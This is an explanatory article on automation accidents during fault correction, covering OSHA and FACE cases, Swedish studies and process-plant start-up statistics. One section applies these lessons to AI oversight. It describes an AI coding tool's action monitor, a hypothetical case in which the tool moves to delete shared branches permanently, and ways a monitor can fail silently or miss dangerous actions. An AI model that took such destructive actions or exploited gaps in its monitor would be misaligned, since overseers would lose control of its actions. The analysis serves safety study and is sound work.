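# Accidents during troubleshooting of automated systems, and what they imply for AI oversight

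## What is a troubleshooting mode?

A *troubleshooting mode* is the state of an automated system while people find and clear a fault, from their first intervention until normal running resumes. Accident researchers in Sweden have studied troubleshooting since at least the 1980s, because it brings people within reach of machines that normally run with nobody nearby.

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors, describes an accident at a robot installation. A worker from a service company was cleaning a reflector that directed a beam of light, called a photobeam, to a sensor. The sensor's signal changes when dirt or an object blocks the light. The robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its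 programmed path, and the robot struck the worker.

OSHA gives no date or place and does not state how badly the robot hurt the worker, so the case shows how such an injury can happen but not how often. OSHA offers only "possible" causes, which are that the cell had too little safeguarding and that nobody had considered locking off the power. It adds that nobody should service a robot in automatic mode unless a safeguard stops it and prevents a restart. The cleaning and the sensor both worked, and the program resumed where it had stopped, so nothing in the account points to a malfunction at the moment of injury.

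*Accident risk and safety protection in automated production* (Backström 1996), a doctoral thesis from Lund, supplied the usual name for such events. An *automation accident* is one in which the energy that injures a person was, or should have been, under the control of automatic equipment. This includes injuries from a machine that moves when its controls should have held it still, but not a worker's slip on an oily floor next to a robot. According to Backström, at the moment of injury a person is in the zone where the machine moves, the machine is moving, and no safety device prevents either. Before the cleaning, every condition except the movement was met, and the repair set the machine moving.

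Automatic and manual modes are settings on a robot's controls. A troubleshooting mode is a state of the whole system, including the people, and may not correspond to any switch. In the photobeam case, the system was in a troubleshooting mode because a person was correcting a fault, but the robot's controls were still set for production.

*Degraded mode* is continued operation with a normal control or protection missing. Plants sometimes enter it on purpose. OSHA accepts that some repairs need the power on and people inside the robot's safety fence. It advises manual mode for that work, and warns that some of the safeguards used in automatic mode may then be inactive. Other protections partly replace them by limiting the robot to 250 millimetres per second and letting it move only while the worker holds a three-position switch in its middle position.

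An *exposure window* is the period from when a protection stops working until it works again, during which harm is more likely. If a fitter disables the switch on a safety gate at ten o'clock and restores it at twenty to eleven, the window lasts forty minutes, whether or not anyone goes inside. The photobeam case is harder to time. If the cell never had a device that kept the robot still while someone was in reach, the window had been open since installation, and the cleaning job was only the time when a person was within the robot's reach. An exposure window can therefore stay open for months with nobody troubleshooting. Conversely, a crew that has properly cut off and locked out a machine's power can spend all day on a fault with very little exposure to the machine's movements.

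### Why a stopped machine may still be ready to move

The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia of Occupational Health and Safety counts equipment as automated if it can start a movement, or change its direction or function, without a person directly intervening. Such equipment needs sensors, a controller, or both. A sensor produces a signal about its surroundings, such as whether a part has arrived or a door is shut. The controller, usually a small industrial computer, runs a stored program that uses these signals to send commands to motors and valves. An interlock allows something to happen only while a certain condition holds. For example, NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, recommends fencing robots off with gates whose electrical interlocks stop the robot when the gate opens, with light curtains or floor sensors as a backup.

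Tripping a light sensor at the fence therefore stops the machine, but tripping one inside the fence, where sensors track the work, may start it. Nebraska FACE, a state programme that investigates deaths at work, reported that in June 1999 a 23-year-old operator's foot tripped a light sensor and a computer-controlled platform came down and crushed his skull. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) describes a similar death at a fertiliser factory. The operator had entered the fenced area with the robot's power still on and accidentally set off a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him against steel rollers.

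A robot waiting for a signal looks much like one that is switched off. Some stops deliberately leave the power on, such as what OSHA calls a safety-rated monitored stop. The motors stay powered while the system holds the robot still, which reduces wear and lets the robot resume sooner. The robot may then restart without anyone pressing a button if the sensors have found the area empty. Workers in the area therefore depend on the sensors to keep detecting them.

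The legal standard is stricter for repair work. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* requires a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker or a line valve, and where possible a lock that keeps the device in the safe position. Push buttons and selector switches do not qualify, because they act on the control circuit and leave the energy connected. Disconnecting the supply may not be enough, because a machine still counts as energized under the rule if it contains stored energy, for example in a spring, a capacitor or a pressurised cylinder. A start signal can also remain in the control system and set off a movement later, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia.

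A better-documented death, in Washington State in December 2015, followed the same course as the photobeam case. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) describes a water-bottling plant whose driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers should press the emergency stop before removing the obstacle, so that the vehicle could not move until someone reset it manually. Otherwise it resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator reached under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, to pull away a strip of plastic wrap. The forks came down and killed him. Other employees said that such strips frequently set off the alarms, so people had probably cleared them many times before.

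### What fault correction leaves out

People go near automated machines for many reasons, and accident statistics often group them together. Besides the accident at the photobeam, OSHA's robot chapter lists three others, none of which clearly happened during an attempt to correct a fault. In one, a robot made a move during programming that a worker did not expect. In another, a worker entered a robot's space during automatic operation and the robot pinned the worker against a post. In the third, someone knocked a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

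Troubleshooting differs from planned maintenance, which is scheduled and usually has a written procedure and a machine in a known condition. A fault can happen at any time, its cause is unknown at first, and production may be on hold. OSHA names the pressure to resume quickly as a hazard in itself, since people in a hurry skip steps. Programming and the first start-up of a new installation are also separate from troubleshooting, and their dangers are chiefly undiscovered errors in design and assembly. Restarting after a repair, however, is part of the troubleshooting mode, which lasts until the machine is running normally again.

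The available records rarely make these distinctions. OSHA's lockout rule has a single category, "servicing and/or maintenance", that covers everything from construction and setting up to inspection, cleaning and unjamming. This is sensible for a rule about locks, because the same lock protects everyone. Clearing a jam during ordinary production falls under the rule only if the worker must bypass a guard or put part of the body into a danger zone, and even then minor, routine servicing is exempt if it is done with other effective protection. The rule can therefore cover one worker who clears a jam but not another who clears the same kind of jam.

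Studies also group these activities differently, so percentages from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) recorded whether maintenance was under way at the time of each death, counting "emergency or planned" maintenance as one item, although some case descriptions were detailed enough to identify unjamming, sensor cleaning and troubleshooting. OSHA's summary of older Swedish and Japanese studies groups repair with programming, testing and set-up. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, some studies of production disturbances counted only problems and stops during regular production, while others included problems in setting up the work.

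### Monitors and evaluators

Some automatic protections guard against the actions of software. Here, a *monitor* is an automated check that watches an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets a language model run commands on a user's computer. At first the user had to approve commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a second model checks the riskier actions before they take effect, "acting as a substitute for a human approver". The tool can read files and edit those inside the project without this check. Suppose a user asks the tool to clean up old branches, which are lines of work in a code archive, and it prepares to delete branches on the shared server. The monitor should block the deletion because the request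 was vague and the deletion might be permanent.

An *evaluator* judges a model or its outputs, usually before somebody decides whether to release the model or train it further. Before Anthropic made this monitor the default, it had a model grade past sessions that its safety systems had flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the grader scored harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace and 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. A separate score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic cited the results among its reasons for the change.

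A monitor and an evaluator can fail in different ways. A monitor that stops working lets individual actions through for as long as the fault lasts. An evaluator doesn't block actions directly, but if it scores wrongly, the error goes into a decision that may govern a very large number of sessions even after someone has repaired the evaluator. The evaluator's exposure window arguably stays open until somebody revisits that decision.

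*Human fallback* is an arrangement in which people take over a task when the automation that normally does it fails. Claude Code has a similar arrangement, in which the tool goes back to asking the user for approval after its monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The monitor is still working when this happens, but the handover is of the same kind, because a person who had stopped checking commands starts checking them again. Applying lessons from machine accidents to this situation relies on an analogy, which could fail because the user, unlike the worker at the photobeam, is in no physical danger.

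### Announced and silent failures

The forklift in Washington sounded an alarm when it stopped. An AI monitor that goes offline may likewise return an error message, so everyone who depends on it can find out. These announced failures may be dangerous, but people at least know that they have something to replace.

A *silent failure* is a loss of function that no alarm or outage notice reveals. The close equivalent in aviation is a latent failure, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines as one "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". In a factory, a silent failure might be a sensor that has come loose from its mounting. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists having no way to confirm that safety devices work as a significant risk factor. An AI monitor might fail silently if a software update cut off the end of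 every long command before the monitor received it. The monitor would still respond promptly, and most of its answers would still be right.

A silent failure is a drop below a check's normal performance, which may already be imperfect. Anthropic's monitor missed about one in six of a small set of real dangerous actions when it was working as designed, so a user who saw one bad command go through could not tell whether the monitor had failed or this was one of its ordinary misses. One remedy is to plant a *seeded error*, a known error, among real cases and see whether the check finds it. Another, common in industrial controls, is to run two independent channels and compare them, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. The ILO Encyclopaedia points out that a single disturbance can put both channels out of order in the same way, in which case they agree and the fault goes undetected.

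The difference also changes how one measures the exposure window. After an announced failure, the window starts at the alarm, and a faster repair shortens it. After a silent failure, nobody knows when the window started, so the FAA uses a more cautious quantity, *exposure time*, which runs from when an item was last known to be working until it is next known to be working. If engineers test a safety device every 30 days and find it dead, the exposure time is at least 30 days. The device may have failed at any point since the last test, and if every day was equally likely, it had been dead for 15 days on average. During that time there was no human fallback, because nobody knew that one was needed. Testing the device more often would shorten the exposure time, whereas repairing it faster would hardly help.

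When people take over from a failed automatic protection, we need to know how much the risk rises, for how long, and for whom. The size and duration of the rise have to be considered together. If harm normally occurs at a rate *r* per hour, and at a higher rate *s* during an exposure window of *t* hours, the expected extra harm is (*s* − *r*) × *t*. A tenfold rise for six minutes adds 0.9 times the expected harm of a normal hour, while a doubling for a week adds 168 times. In the photobeam case, the person doing the repair was the one in the robot's path. When a tired user approves a command that deletes a company's database, the harm falls mostly on other people, who may not know that anyone was checking.

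## Do most automation accidents happen during troubleshooting?

In some factories, most automation accidents happen during troubleshooting. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, most studies find that between one-third and two-thirds of automation accidents happen while someone is correcting a production disturbance, such as a jammed part. The share may be large because an hour of troubleshooting is far more dangerous than an hour of other work, or because troubleshooting is the main reason anyone goes near the machine. We can't tell from the share alone which explanation applies, or how badly people get hurt.

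The ILO Encyclopaedia also does not list the studies behind the range. Nearly all the research on automation accidents that it cites by name is by Backström and various colleagues, so "most studies" may mean a few related projects. It attributes the spread to differences between types of production and in how researchers classify tasks, among other things. But the range has the advantage of being specific to automation accidents and fault correction, whereas other counts include every accident involving a robot or every kind of maintenance.

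### Robot deaths in the United States

Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a national register that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and other documents. Layne looked for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the case descriptions to check that a robot had played a part, and found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. Of the 41 descriptions, 24 (59%) mention maintenance, and 17 of those give the type. In 12 of those 17 cases, the worker was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

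Those 12 deaths are 71% of the 17 but only 29% of the 41, and neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of deaths that happened during fault correction. Seven more people died during maintenance of an unspecified type. The descriptions of another 17 deaths don't mention maintenance, perhaps because the worker was doing something else or because the writer left it out. If all 24 of these people had been correcting a fault, the total would be 36 deaths, or 88% of the 41. The true share is probably well inside the range of 29% to 88%, but the descriptions don't have enough detail to narrow it. Layne treats the figures for maintenance as lower bounds for the same reason.

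A researcher who counted maintenance deaths using only the register's code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning would find 11 of the 41 deaths (27%), compared with the 24 found by reading the descriptions. Part of the gap is legitimate, since workers struck by a robot during maintenance belong under a different code from those caught in one.

Some of the 41 deaths may not be automation accidents in Backström's sense. Layne would have counted a worker who fell from a height while maintaining a robot, even though the robot's energy would not have caused the injury. In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. It is unclear how many of the 24 maintenance deaths are among those 32.

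The share also rose over time. Maintenance is mentioned in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 (42%) and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017 (73%). Better fences may have made ordinary running safer and left maintenance as the main danger, but the descriptions also became more detailed, and from 2011 the register allowed much more space for them. The type of robot, which a hurried writer could easily omit, appears in 10 of the earlier descriptions and 20 of the later ones, so both periods have four mentions of maintenance for every five of robot type. If fuller descriptions raised both in the same proportion, better recording could account for the entire rise.

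With so few deaths, the match may be luck. But both of Layne's explanations concern the records: safety professionals were paying more attention to robots, and the register's staff had become better at collecting details. If that is right, maintenance's share of robot deaths did not rise, and the later figure of 73% is closer to what the share had been all along.

### Injuries in Sweden and Ohio

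An older set of Swedish cases gives less support to the claim that most accidents happen during fault correction. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a study by Carlsson of 36 robot accidents that injured Swedish workers. Fourteen happened during normal operation, and 15 while someone was repairing, programming or setting up the robot. The paper does not account for the other seven, so between 39% and 58% of the accidents happened during normal operation.

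The figure of 15 overstates troubleshooting because it includes programming and setting up, which are different jobs. But some of the 14 injuries during "normal operation" may have happened during troubleshooting, because that label describes the robot and doesn't specify what the worker was doing. A researcher could reasonably have filed the photobeam accident under it, because the robot was in automatic mode. Carlsson's figures therefore don't show that troubleshooting caused fewer than half of the injuries, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all robot injuries happen during repair.

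The American death that Sanderson and colleagues investigated is just as hard to classify. In July 1984 a robot at a die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel post while running its ordinary cycle. Nobody knew why he had entered the robot's work area. He had an air hose with him, and several coworkers thought he might have been clearing scrap metal off the floor, which would be housekeeping rather than fault repair. Yet Sanderson and colleagues, comparing his death with four in Japan, wrote that the victims had gone in to deal with problems they perceived. That fits the Japanese worker who climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, but it fits less well with another, whom a welding robot killed after a coworker started it without knowing he was there. The published description of that case mentions no problem he was trying to solve.

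A much larger collection of injuries comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of the state's workers' compensation insurer. Three reviewers read 2,399 candidate claims and kept 1,076. They coded how each injury happened and whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, among other details. They did not code what the worker was doing with the robot, so the study does not show what share of the injuries happened during troubleshooting.

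Most of the claims were for minor injuries. In 85%, the insurer paid only for medical care and the worker missed no more than seven days. Many claims also fall outside the definition of an automation accident. About 21% involved overexertion, for example from lifting parts, and 11% were falls, slips and trips. The robot's power was off in 19%. Adding the tasks now would be difficult because each description is only one to three sentences long. In a third of the claims, the reviewers could not even tell whether the robot had power.

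Job titles are a poor guide to what workers were doing when they were injured. Industrial machinery mechanics made only 5% of the Ohio claims, fewer than half as many as welders and workers in related trades, but this figure could understate injuries during fault clearing because other workers may clear the faults. At two Swedish vehicle plants described in the ILO Encyclopaedia, operators normally dealt with disturbances, and 82% of the people injured by automated machines were operators or other production workers. At companies that bar operators from the machining area, maintenance staff suffer more of the injuries.

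*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined more serious injuries and found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these, which mostly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head or torso. The paper looked for patterns in both tasks and causes, and concluded that the reports need more structured and detailed narratives. Adding a box for "correcting a fault or stoppage" to the report form would probably do more to show whether most accidents happen during troubleshooting than another keyword search would.

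### From a share of accidents to a rate

Suppose that researchers did agree on the share. To get from there to the danger of an hour's troubleshooting, they would need to know how many hours people spend on it. Let *p* be the share of accidents that happen during troubleshooting and *q* the share of time that troubleshooting takes up. If there are *N* accidents in *H* hours, the rate during troubleshooting is *pN* / *qH*, and the rate the rest of the time is (1 − *p*)*N* / (1 − *q*)*H*. Dividing one by the other cancels *N* and *H*:

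rate ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) / (*q* / (1 − *q*))

Suppose a robot cell runs for 2,000 hours a year, people spend 40 of those hours troubleshooting, and 55% of the accidents happen during that time. Then *p* is 0.55 and *q* is 0.02, and the ratio is (0.55/0.45) / (0.02/0.98), so an hour of troubleshooting looks about 60 times as dangerous as an hour of other operation.

But for most of the other 1,960 hours, nobody is inside the fence for the robot to hit. Suppose people are within reach for only 100 hours a year: 40 hours of troubleshooting and 60 hours of cleaning, adjustment and other work. All the accidents must happen in those 100 hours. Now *q* is 0.4, and the ratio is (0.55/0.45) / (0.4/0.6), or about 1.8. The same accidents give a lower ratio because troubleshooting is now compared only with other work done close to the robot.

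Both ratios are correct, but they suit different purposes. The 60 is the right one for a manager deciding when to have a first-aider standing by, and the 1.8 for judging whether troubleshooting adds dangers beyond those of standing next to a robot. If the true ratio were 1.8, most of the safety benefit would come from keeping people out of reach or cutting the power, whatever they had gone in to do, and special training in fault-finding would help less.

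The choice of comparison rate also affects how many accidents one can attribute to troubleshooting. Suppose the cell, or many like it, has 100 accidents over the years, 55 of them during troubleshooting. At the average rate for the rest of the running time, there would have been about one accident in the same hours, so 54 of the 55 are extra. At the rate for other work within reach of the machinery, there would have been 30, so only 25 are extra. Which figure is better depends on what people would have been doing without the fault. In a fully fenced cell they would mostly have stayed outside, which favours 54.

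The calculation based on time within reach can also understate the risk of troubleshooting. A technician may spend most of a repair outside the fence, reading error messages or waiting for a spare part. If only 10 of the 40 hours are spent within reach, and the 60 hours of other work stay the same, the ratio becomes (0.55/0.45) / (10/60), or about 7. A study that timed repairs from the maintenance log would miss this difference because it would count all 40 hours.

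The accident rate is higher during troubleshooting than at other times whenever troubleshooting's share of accidents exceeds its share of time, so exact hours are not always needed. The ILO Encyclopaedia's lowest figure is that one-third of accidents happen during fault correction. Even at that figure, the rate is higher unless people spend at least a third of the running hours on faults, which would be unusual for a production line. But troubleshooting could much more plausibly take up a third, or even two-thirds, of the time people spend within reach of a machine, especially one that otherwise needs nobody. If only that time is counted, the share of accidents alone is not enough to establish a higher rate.

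Better automation can raise the share of accidents that happen during troubleshooting without making troubleshooting more dangerous. Suppose a machine causes ten injuries a year, five while workers load it by hand and five while they clear jams. The factory installs an automatic loader, and the five loading injuries stop. The share of injuries that happen while clearing jams rises from 50% to 100%, even though total injuries have halved and clearing a jam is as risky as before.

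None of the robot studies measured the hours people spent on each task, and those that give rates divide by something else. For example, Carlsson and colleagues, cited by Sanderson and colleagues, reported one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates for Ohio because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. This also complicates their finding that yearly claims fell by about half over the two decades, since the number of people working with robots may also have changed.

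The Swedish vehicle plants come closest to a comparison. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports 15 automation accidents a year there for every 1,000 operators and 6 for every 1,000 maintenance workers. The higher rate for operators doesn't show that running the machines was more dangerous than repairing them, because operators also cleared most of the disturbances, so their rate mixes accidents from ordinary running with accidents from troubleshooting. The rates are also per person rather than per hour, so an operator who reaches into a machine for ten minutes a day counts the same as a mechanic who works inside one all morning.

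### Start-up in process plants

Some claims about accident rates at refineries and chemical plants are bolder. Accidents there are mostly fires, explosions and toxic releases, and the statistics usually group them by the state of the plant, such as normal operation, start-up, shutdown or maintenance. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) states in a digest of its investigations that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. Other organizations have repeated the figure.

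Start-up overlaps only partly with troubleshooting, because a restart may follow a planned overhaul rather than a repair. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), a warning from the US Environmental Protection Agency to the companies it regulates, describes four accidents, two that followed planned work and two that followed troubleshooting. Fires broke out at a Phillips 66 refinery in 2019 and a Kuraray plant in 2018 as each restarted after planned work. At a Williams plant in 2013, a heat exchanger ruptured after operators switched to it from another that they suspected was fouled. At a DuPont pesticide plant in Texas in 2014, a toxic gas killed four people after workers had spent several days finding and clearing a blocked pipe. EPA chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show what share of start-up accidents follow troubleshooting.

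The CSB digest takes the "five times" figure from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored organization. The handbook's source is the 14th edition (1992) of *Large Property Damage Losses in the Hydrocarbon-Chemical Industries*, a list of expensive accidents published by the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020), advice from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers on restarting plants after Covid closures, repeats the figure but describes its source only as "Based on U.S. data".

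A few years earlier, two of the broker's consultants had analysed the 12th edition of the list in *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* (Krembs and Connolly, 1990). They examined the 150 largest losses in the 30 years up to January 1989, which ranged from $9.5 million to $309 million after adjustment for inflation. These sums include property damage and cleanup but not the cost of injuries, so an accident that killed several workers but left the equipment undamaged would not have qualified. About a third of the losses occurred outside the United States and Canada.

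Krembs and Connolly found that 36 of the 150 losses, or 24%, happened outside normal operation, which they defined as start-up, shutdown, maintenance on running equipment or a planned overhaul. They give no figure for start-up alone and do not mention a fivefold difference. Their numbers would give a ratio of five if plants spent about 6% of their time outside normal operation. Perhaps somebody did a similar calculation with the later edition, but that is a guess, and the ratio would apply to all abnormal states together.

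The CSB digest also credits CCPS with finding that most incidents occur during start-up, although start-up takes up only a small part of a plant's life. This is hard to reconcile with the digest's "five times more often" claim. If that phrase means five times the rate per hour, start-up would have to take up more than a sixth of a plant's time to produce most incidents. At 2% of the time, it would produce about 9% of them. If the phrase instead means five incidents in start-up for every one in normal operation, start-up's share would be at least 80% wherever few incidents happen in other operating states, and no figure in the 1990 analysis is close to that. The safest reading is that "five times" describes large property losses several decades ago, calculated in a way the digest does not explain, and that it should not be used to measure how often people get hurt.

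Other counts give very different shares. The CSB digest cites *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article by Ostrowski and Keim, for the finding that 50% of refining incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. ExxonMobil led that study, according to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*. The 50% covers all of these events, so it is not the share for start-ups alone.

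CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, gives a much lower share. Of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998, three (8%) occurred during the start-up of continuous processes, which run without a break for months or years. The low figure depends on this narrow category, which excludes others that happened as batch processes started up or during maintenance after a power cut. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a consultancy's summary of a later study of 68 CSB investigations, lists abnormal or non-routine work first among the leading issues. That study counted an average of five contributing causes per incident, so non-routine work could be included even if the plant was running normally.

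At the other extreme, Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, report that 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened during non-routine operations. Unlike most writers, they also consider how much time these operations take. They reason that because continuous plants are typically shut down for 5% of the year or less, a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during start-up, shutdown or maintenance on running equipment than during routine operation. Their arithmetic is sound, since the formula gives about 42 for these inputs.

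Their 5% is harder to defend. It covers only the time a plant is shut down, but maintenance on running equipment happens while the plant is up, and those hours should be counted too. If non-routine work of every type filled 20% of the year, the ratio would be about 9. The sample may also be biased towards the conclusion, because Bridges works for a consultancy that carries out the kind of hazard evaluation the paper recommends, and the list of 47 accidents came from an earlier paper by Bridges and colleagues.

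Applying the same formula to all four shares shows how much depends on the assumption about time:

| Source and category | Share of incidents | Ratio if 2% of time | Ratio if 5% of time | Ratio if 20% of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS: start-up of continuous processes | 8% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Krembs and Connolly: all non-normal operation | 24% | 15 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Ostrowski and Keim: start-up, shutdown, infrequent events | 50% | 49 | 19 | 4.0 |
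| Bridges and Marshall: all non-routine operation | 69% | 109 | 42 | 8.9 |

Some columns are unrealistic for some rows. Continuous plants rarely start up, so 2% of the time or less is plausible for the CCPS count, and even a share of 8% may then mean a rate several times higher than normal. The broader categories take up more time. Krembs and Connolly give the example of a unit that runs for three years and then stops for an overhaul of a few weeks, which is roughly 2% or 3% of the time, but start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance on running equipment add to that. On most reasonable assumptions, the rate is higher outside normal operation, but how much higher is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

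Even a precise ratio would not prove that the intervention caused the accidents. In some of the losses that Krembs and Connolly studied, operators were trying to correct a leak or another known problem, or to shut the process down, when the problem became a disaster. Such a loss is counted as a shutdown or maintenance accident, although the problem came first and doing nothing might have been worse. This matters less at a robot cell, where a jammed part usually hurts nobody until someone reaches in.

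There is also a bias in the other direction. CSB (2005), in a bulletin for plants restarting after Hurricane Katrina, observed that start-up receives more attention and care than normal processing. The recorded accidents happened despite this care, so the rate would presumably be higher if plants treated start-up like normal processing.

### Whether the accidents are more severe

If troubleshooting made accidents more severe, that would matter even if it did not make them more frequent. To test for this, researchers could compare troubleshooting's share of deaths with its share of minor injuries at the same kinds of machine. If it accounted for 60% of the deaths and 30% of the minor injuries, a troubleshooting accident would be about three and a half times as likely to kill as any other. The robot studies do not allow this comparison. Layne covers only deaths, and the Ohio study includes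 many minor injuries but did not classify them by task. Carlsson covers injuries in another country and an earlier decade, and somewhere between 42% and 61% of them fell in the category that includes repair. That range includes the 59% of American deaths for which the record mentions maintenance.

In Swedish sick-leave figures from one of the two vehicle plants in the ILO Encyclopaedia, the median absence after an injury from an automatically controlled movement was four times as long as after an injury from other machine movements. This supports the view that automated machines injure people badly, but it isn't evidence about troubleshooting in particular, because the injuries from automated movements include those from normal running.

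Severity is also hard to measure because a few cases dominate the totals. In Ohio, Suresh and colleagues found that six of 1,076 claims, all for permanent total disability, made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost. Falls, slips and trips were 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost. Reclassifying two or three such cases could reverse a ranking of tasks by average severity, so a study would need many serious injuries with well-described tasks to produce reliable averages.

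CCPS classed three of the 38 process-plant incidents (8%) as start-up incidents, and these three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The bulletin gives no casualty total for the other 35, so these figures aren't evidence that start-up was worse than average. With only three incidents, a single catastrophe could also produce a toll this high.

The toll may be partly due to how many people are nearby. When fire broke out at the Kuraray plant as it prepared to start up after an overhaul, 266 employees and contractors were on site, according to EPA, and 21 of them went to hospital or other outside medical facilities. The same fire would probably have injured fewer people if fewer had been there. If so, plants could reduce the harm by sending everyone who isn't needed off the site before a start-up, even if a fire were just as likely.

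Lists of the largest losses cannot settle the question either, because they leave out the small accidents needed for comparison. Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*, the current successor to the list behind the "five times" figure, still ranks accidents by property damage and excludes the cost of injuries and deaths. Its one new entry is a February 2025 fire at a Californian refinery, which started while workers were preparing for maintenance. Krembs and Connolly themselves warned that analysing frequent small events may lead to quite different conclusions from analysing rare large ones.

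Troubleshooting accounts for a large share of automation accidents, but for most of them only in some studies. It almost certainly causes more accidents per hour than normal operation, because people are usually out of the machine's reach when it runs normally. It is unknown whether troubleshooting is also more dangerous than other work within the machine's reach, because none of these studies recorded the hours spent on each. Troubleshooting accidents are plausibly more severe when workers face a powered machine with its guards open, but no study here has compared them with other accidents at the same machines.

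## How does an attempted repair become an accident?

At an automated assembly line in Sweden, chain-driven conveyors carried connecting rods on pallets, and the pallets jammed 60 to 70 times a shift. To clear a jam, an operator went through a gate in the guard and nudged the pallet into place. Opening the gate should have stopped all movement, but someone had disabled its interlock to avoid a slow restart each time. One day the conveyor started while an operator was poking a pallet loose, and it crushed his middle finger. He was off work for four and a half months.

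*Den kvalificerande erfarenheten* ("The qualifying experience"; Döös, 1997), a thesis on how operators learn from production disturbances, opens with this case. According to Döös, the number of jams and the long sick leave were exceptional, but it was typical that the operator got hurt while deliberately going in to straighten something that had stuck.

### Two ways to get hurt while freeing a part

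*The technical genesis of machine failures leading to occupational accidents* (Backström and Döös, 1997) draws on detailed investigations of 76 automation accidents, 64 of which involved a machine failure. Döös reports that in 53% of the 64 cases, people were making a quick correction to get production going, such as straightening a product or freeing a stuck machine part. In only 14% were they adjusting or repairing the cause of the problem. In another 11% they were dealing with the problem in some other way, such as feeling or checking a part, and in 22% they were not dealing with it at all.

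Most commonly, a workpiece gets stuck or lies crooked, the machine stops, and someone reaches in to correct the workpiece. The accident then usually happens in one of two ways, which the ILO Encyclopaedia describes as rather similar.

In some cases, moving a stuck part into place starts the machine, much as clearing the sensor's view did in the photobeam and forklift accidents. A sensor detects the part, and the controller starts the next movement while the person's hand is still inside. For example, an operator was straightening an engine block that had stuck on a turning table. When a sensor detected that the block was in position, the table turned and trapped him.

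In other cases, the machine moves before the person has freed the part. The person may not have expected it to move at all, or may not have expected it to move so soon or with such force. One operator was removing a cream carton that had fallen into a packaging machine when the machine caught her hand. She said it had moved faster than she thought it would. Döös also includes cases in which the person touches a control button by accident or somebody else starts the machine.

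These accidents need different remedies. If the machine could have restarted only after someone pressed a reset button outside the guard, straightening the engine block alone would not have turned the table. But a reset button may not protect a person whose machine moves before the part is free, because the machine may only have been pausing between movements. Cutting the power before reaching in would prevent most accidents of both types, provided that no stored energy remained.

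According to Backström and Döös, in nearly a third of the 64 accidents a part got stuck, the machine stopped, and someone was injured while correcting the problem. Döös puts the share at about three-fifths, but counts only situations in which someone was handling a disturbance. Neither figure shows which of the two sequences is more common.

Another fairly common task was triggering a sensor by hand because the machine had stopped in the wrong position. The person doing this wants the machine to start, so their mistake is presumably about when or where it will move.

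### The faults that come first

Technical problems contribute to 75% to 85% of automation accidents, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. But in only about a tenth of cases, a technical failure directly released the energy that injured someone, such as when a machine moved although its controls were in the stop position. Much more often, people were injured after they reached into the machine to deal with a technical problem.

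Döös found technical faults in 84% of the 76 accidents and human error at the critical moment in about the same share, so at least two-thirds must have involved both. An analyst who allowed only one cause per accident could classify 84% as technical or about 84% as human error. Döös prefers to separate the conditions that create a risk from the act that triggers the accident. The injured person usually triggered the accident, but the risk came from earlier decisions, such as leaving a recurring fault unrepaired or connecting a guard wrongly.

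Investigators looked more closely at the technical problems in 28 accidents and found mainly jammed, defective or worn-out components. Two cases involved an error in a computer program and one involved electromagnetic interference. Together, these three cases make up 11% of the 28, but if the 28 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 2% to 28%. The evidence is also old, and factories have since installed far more software.

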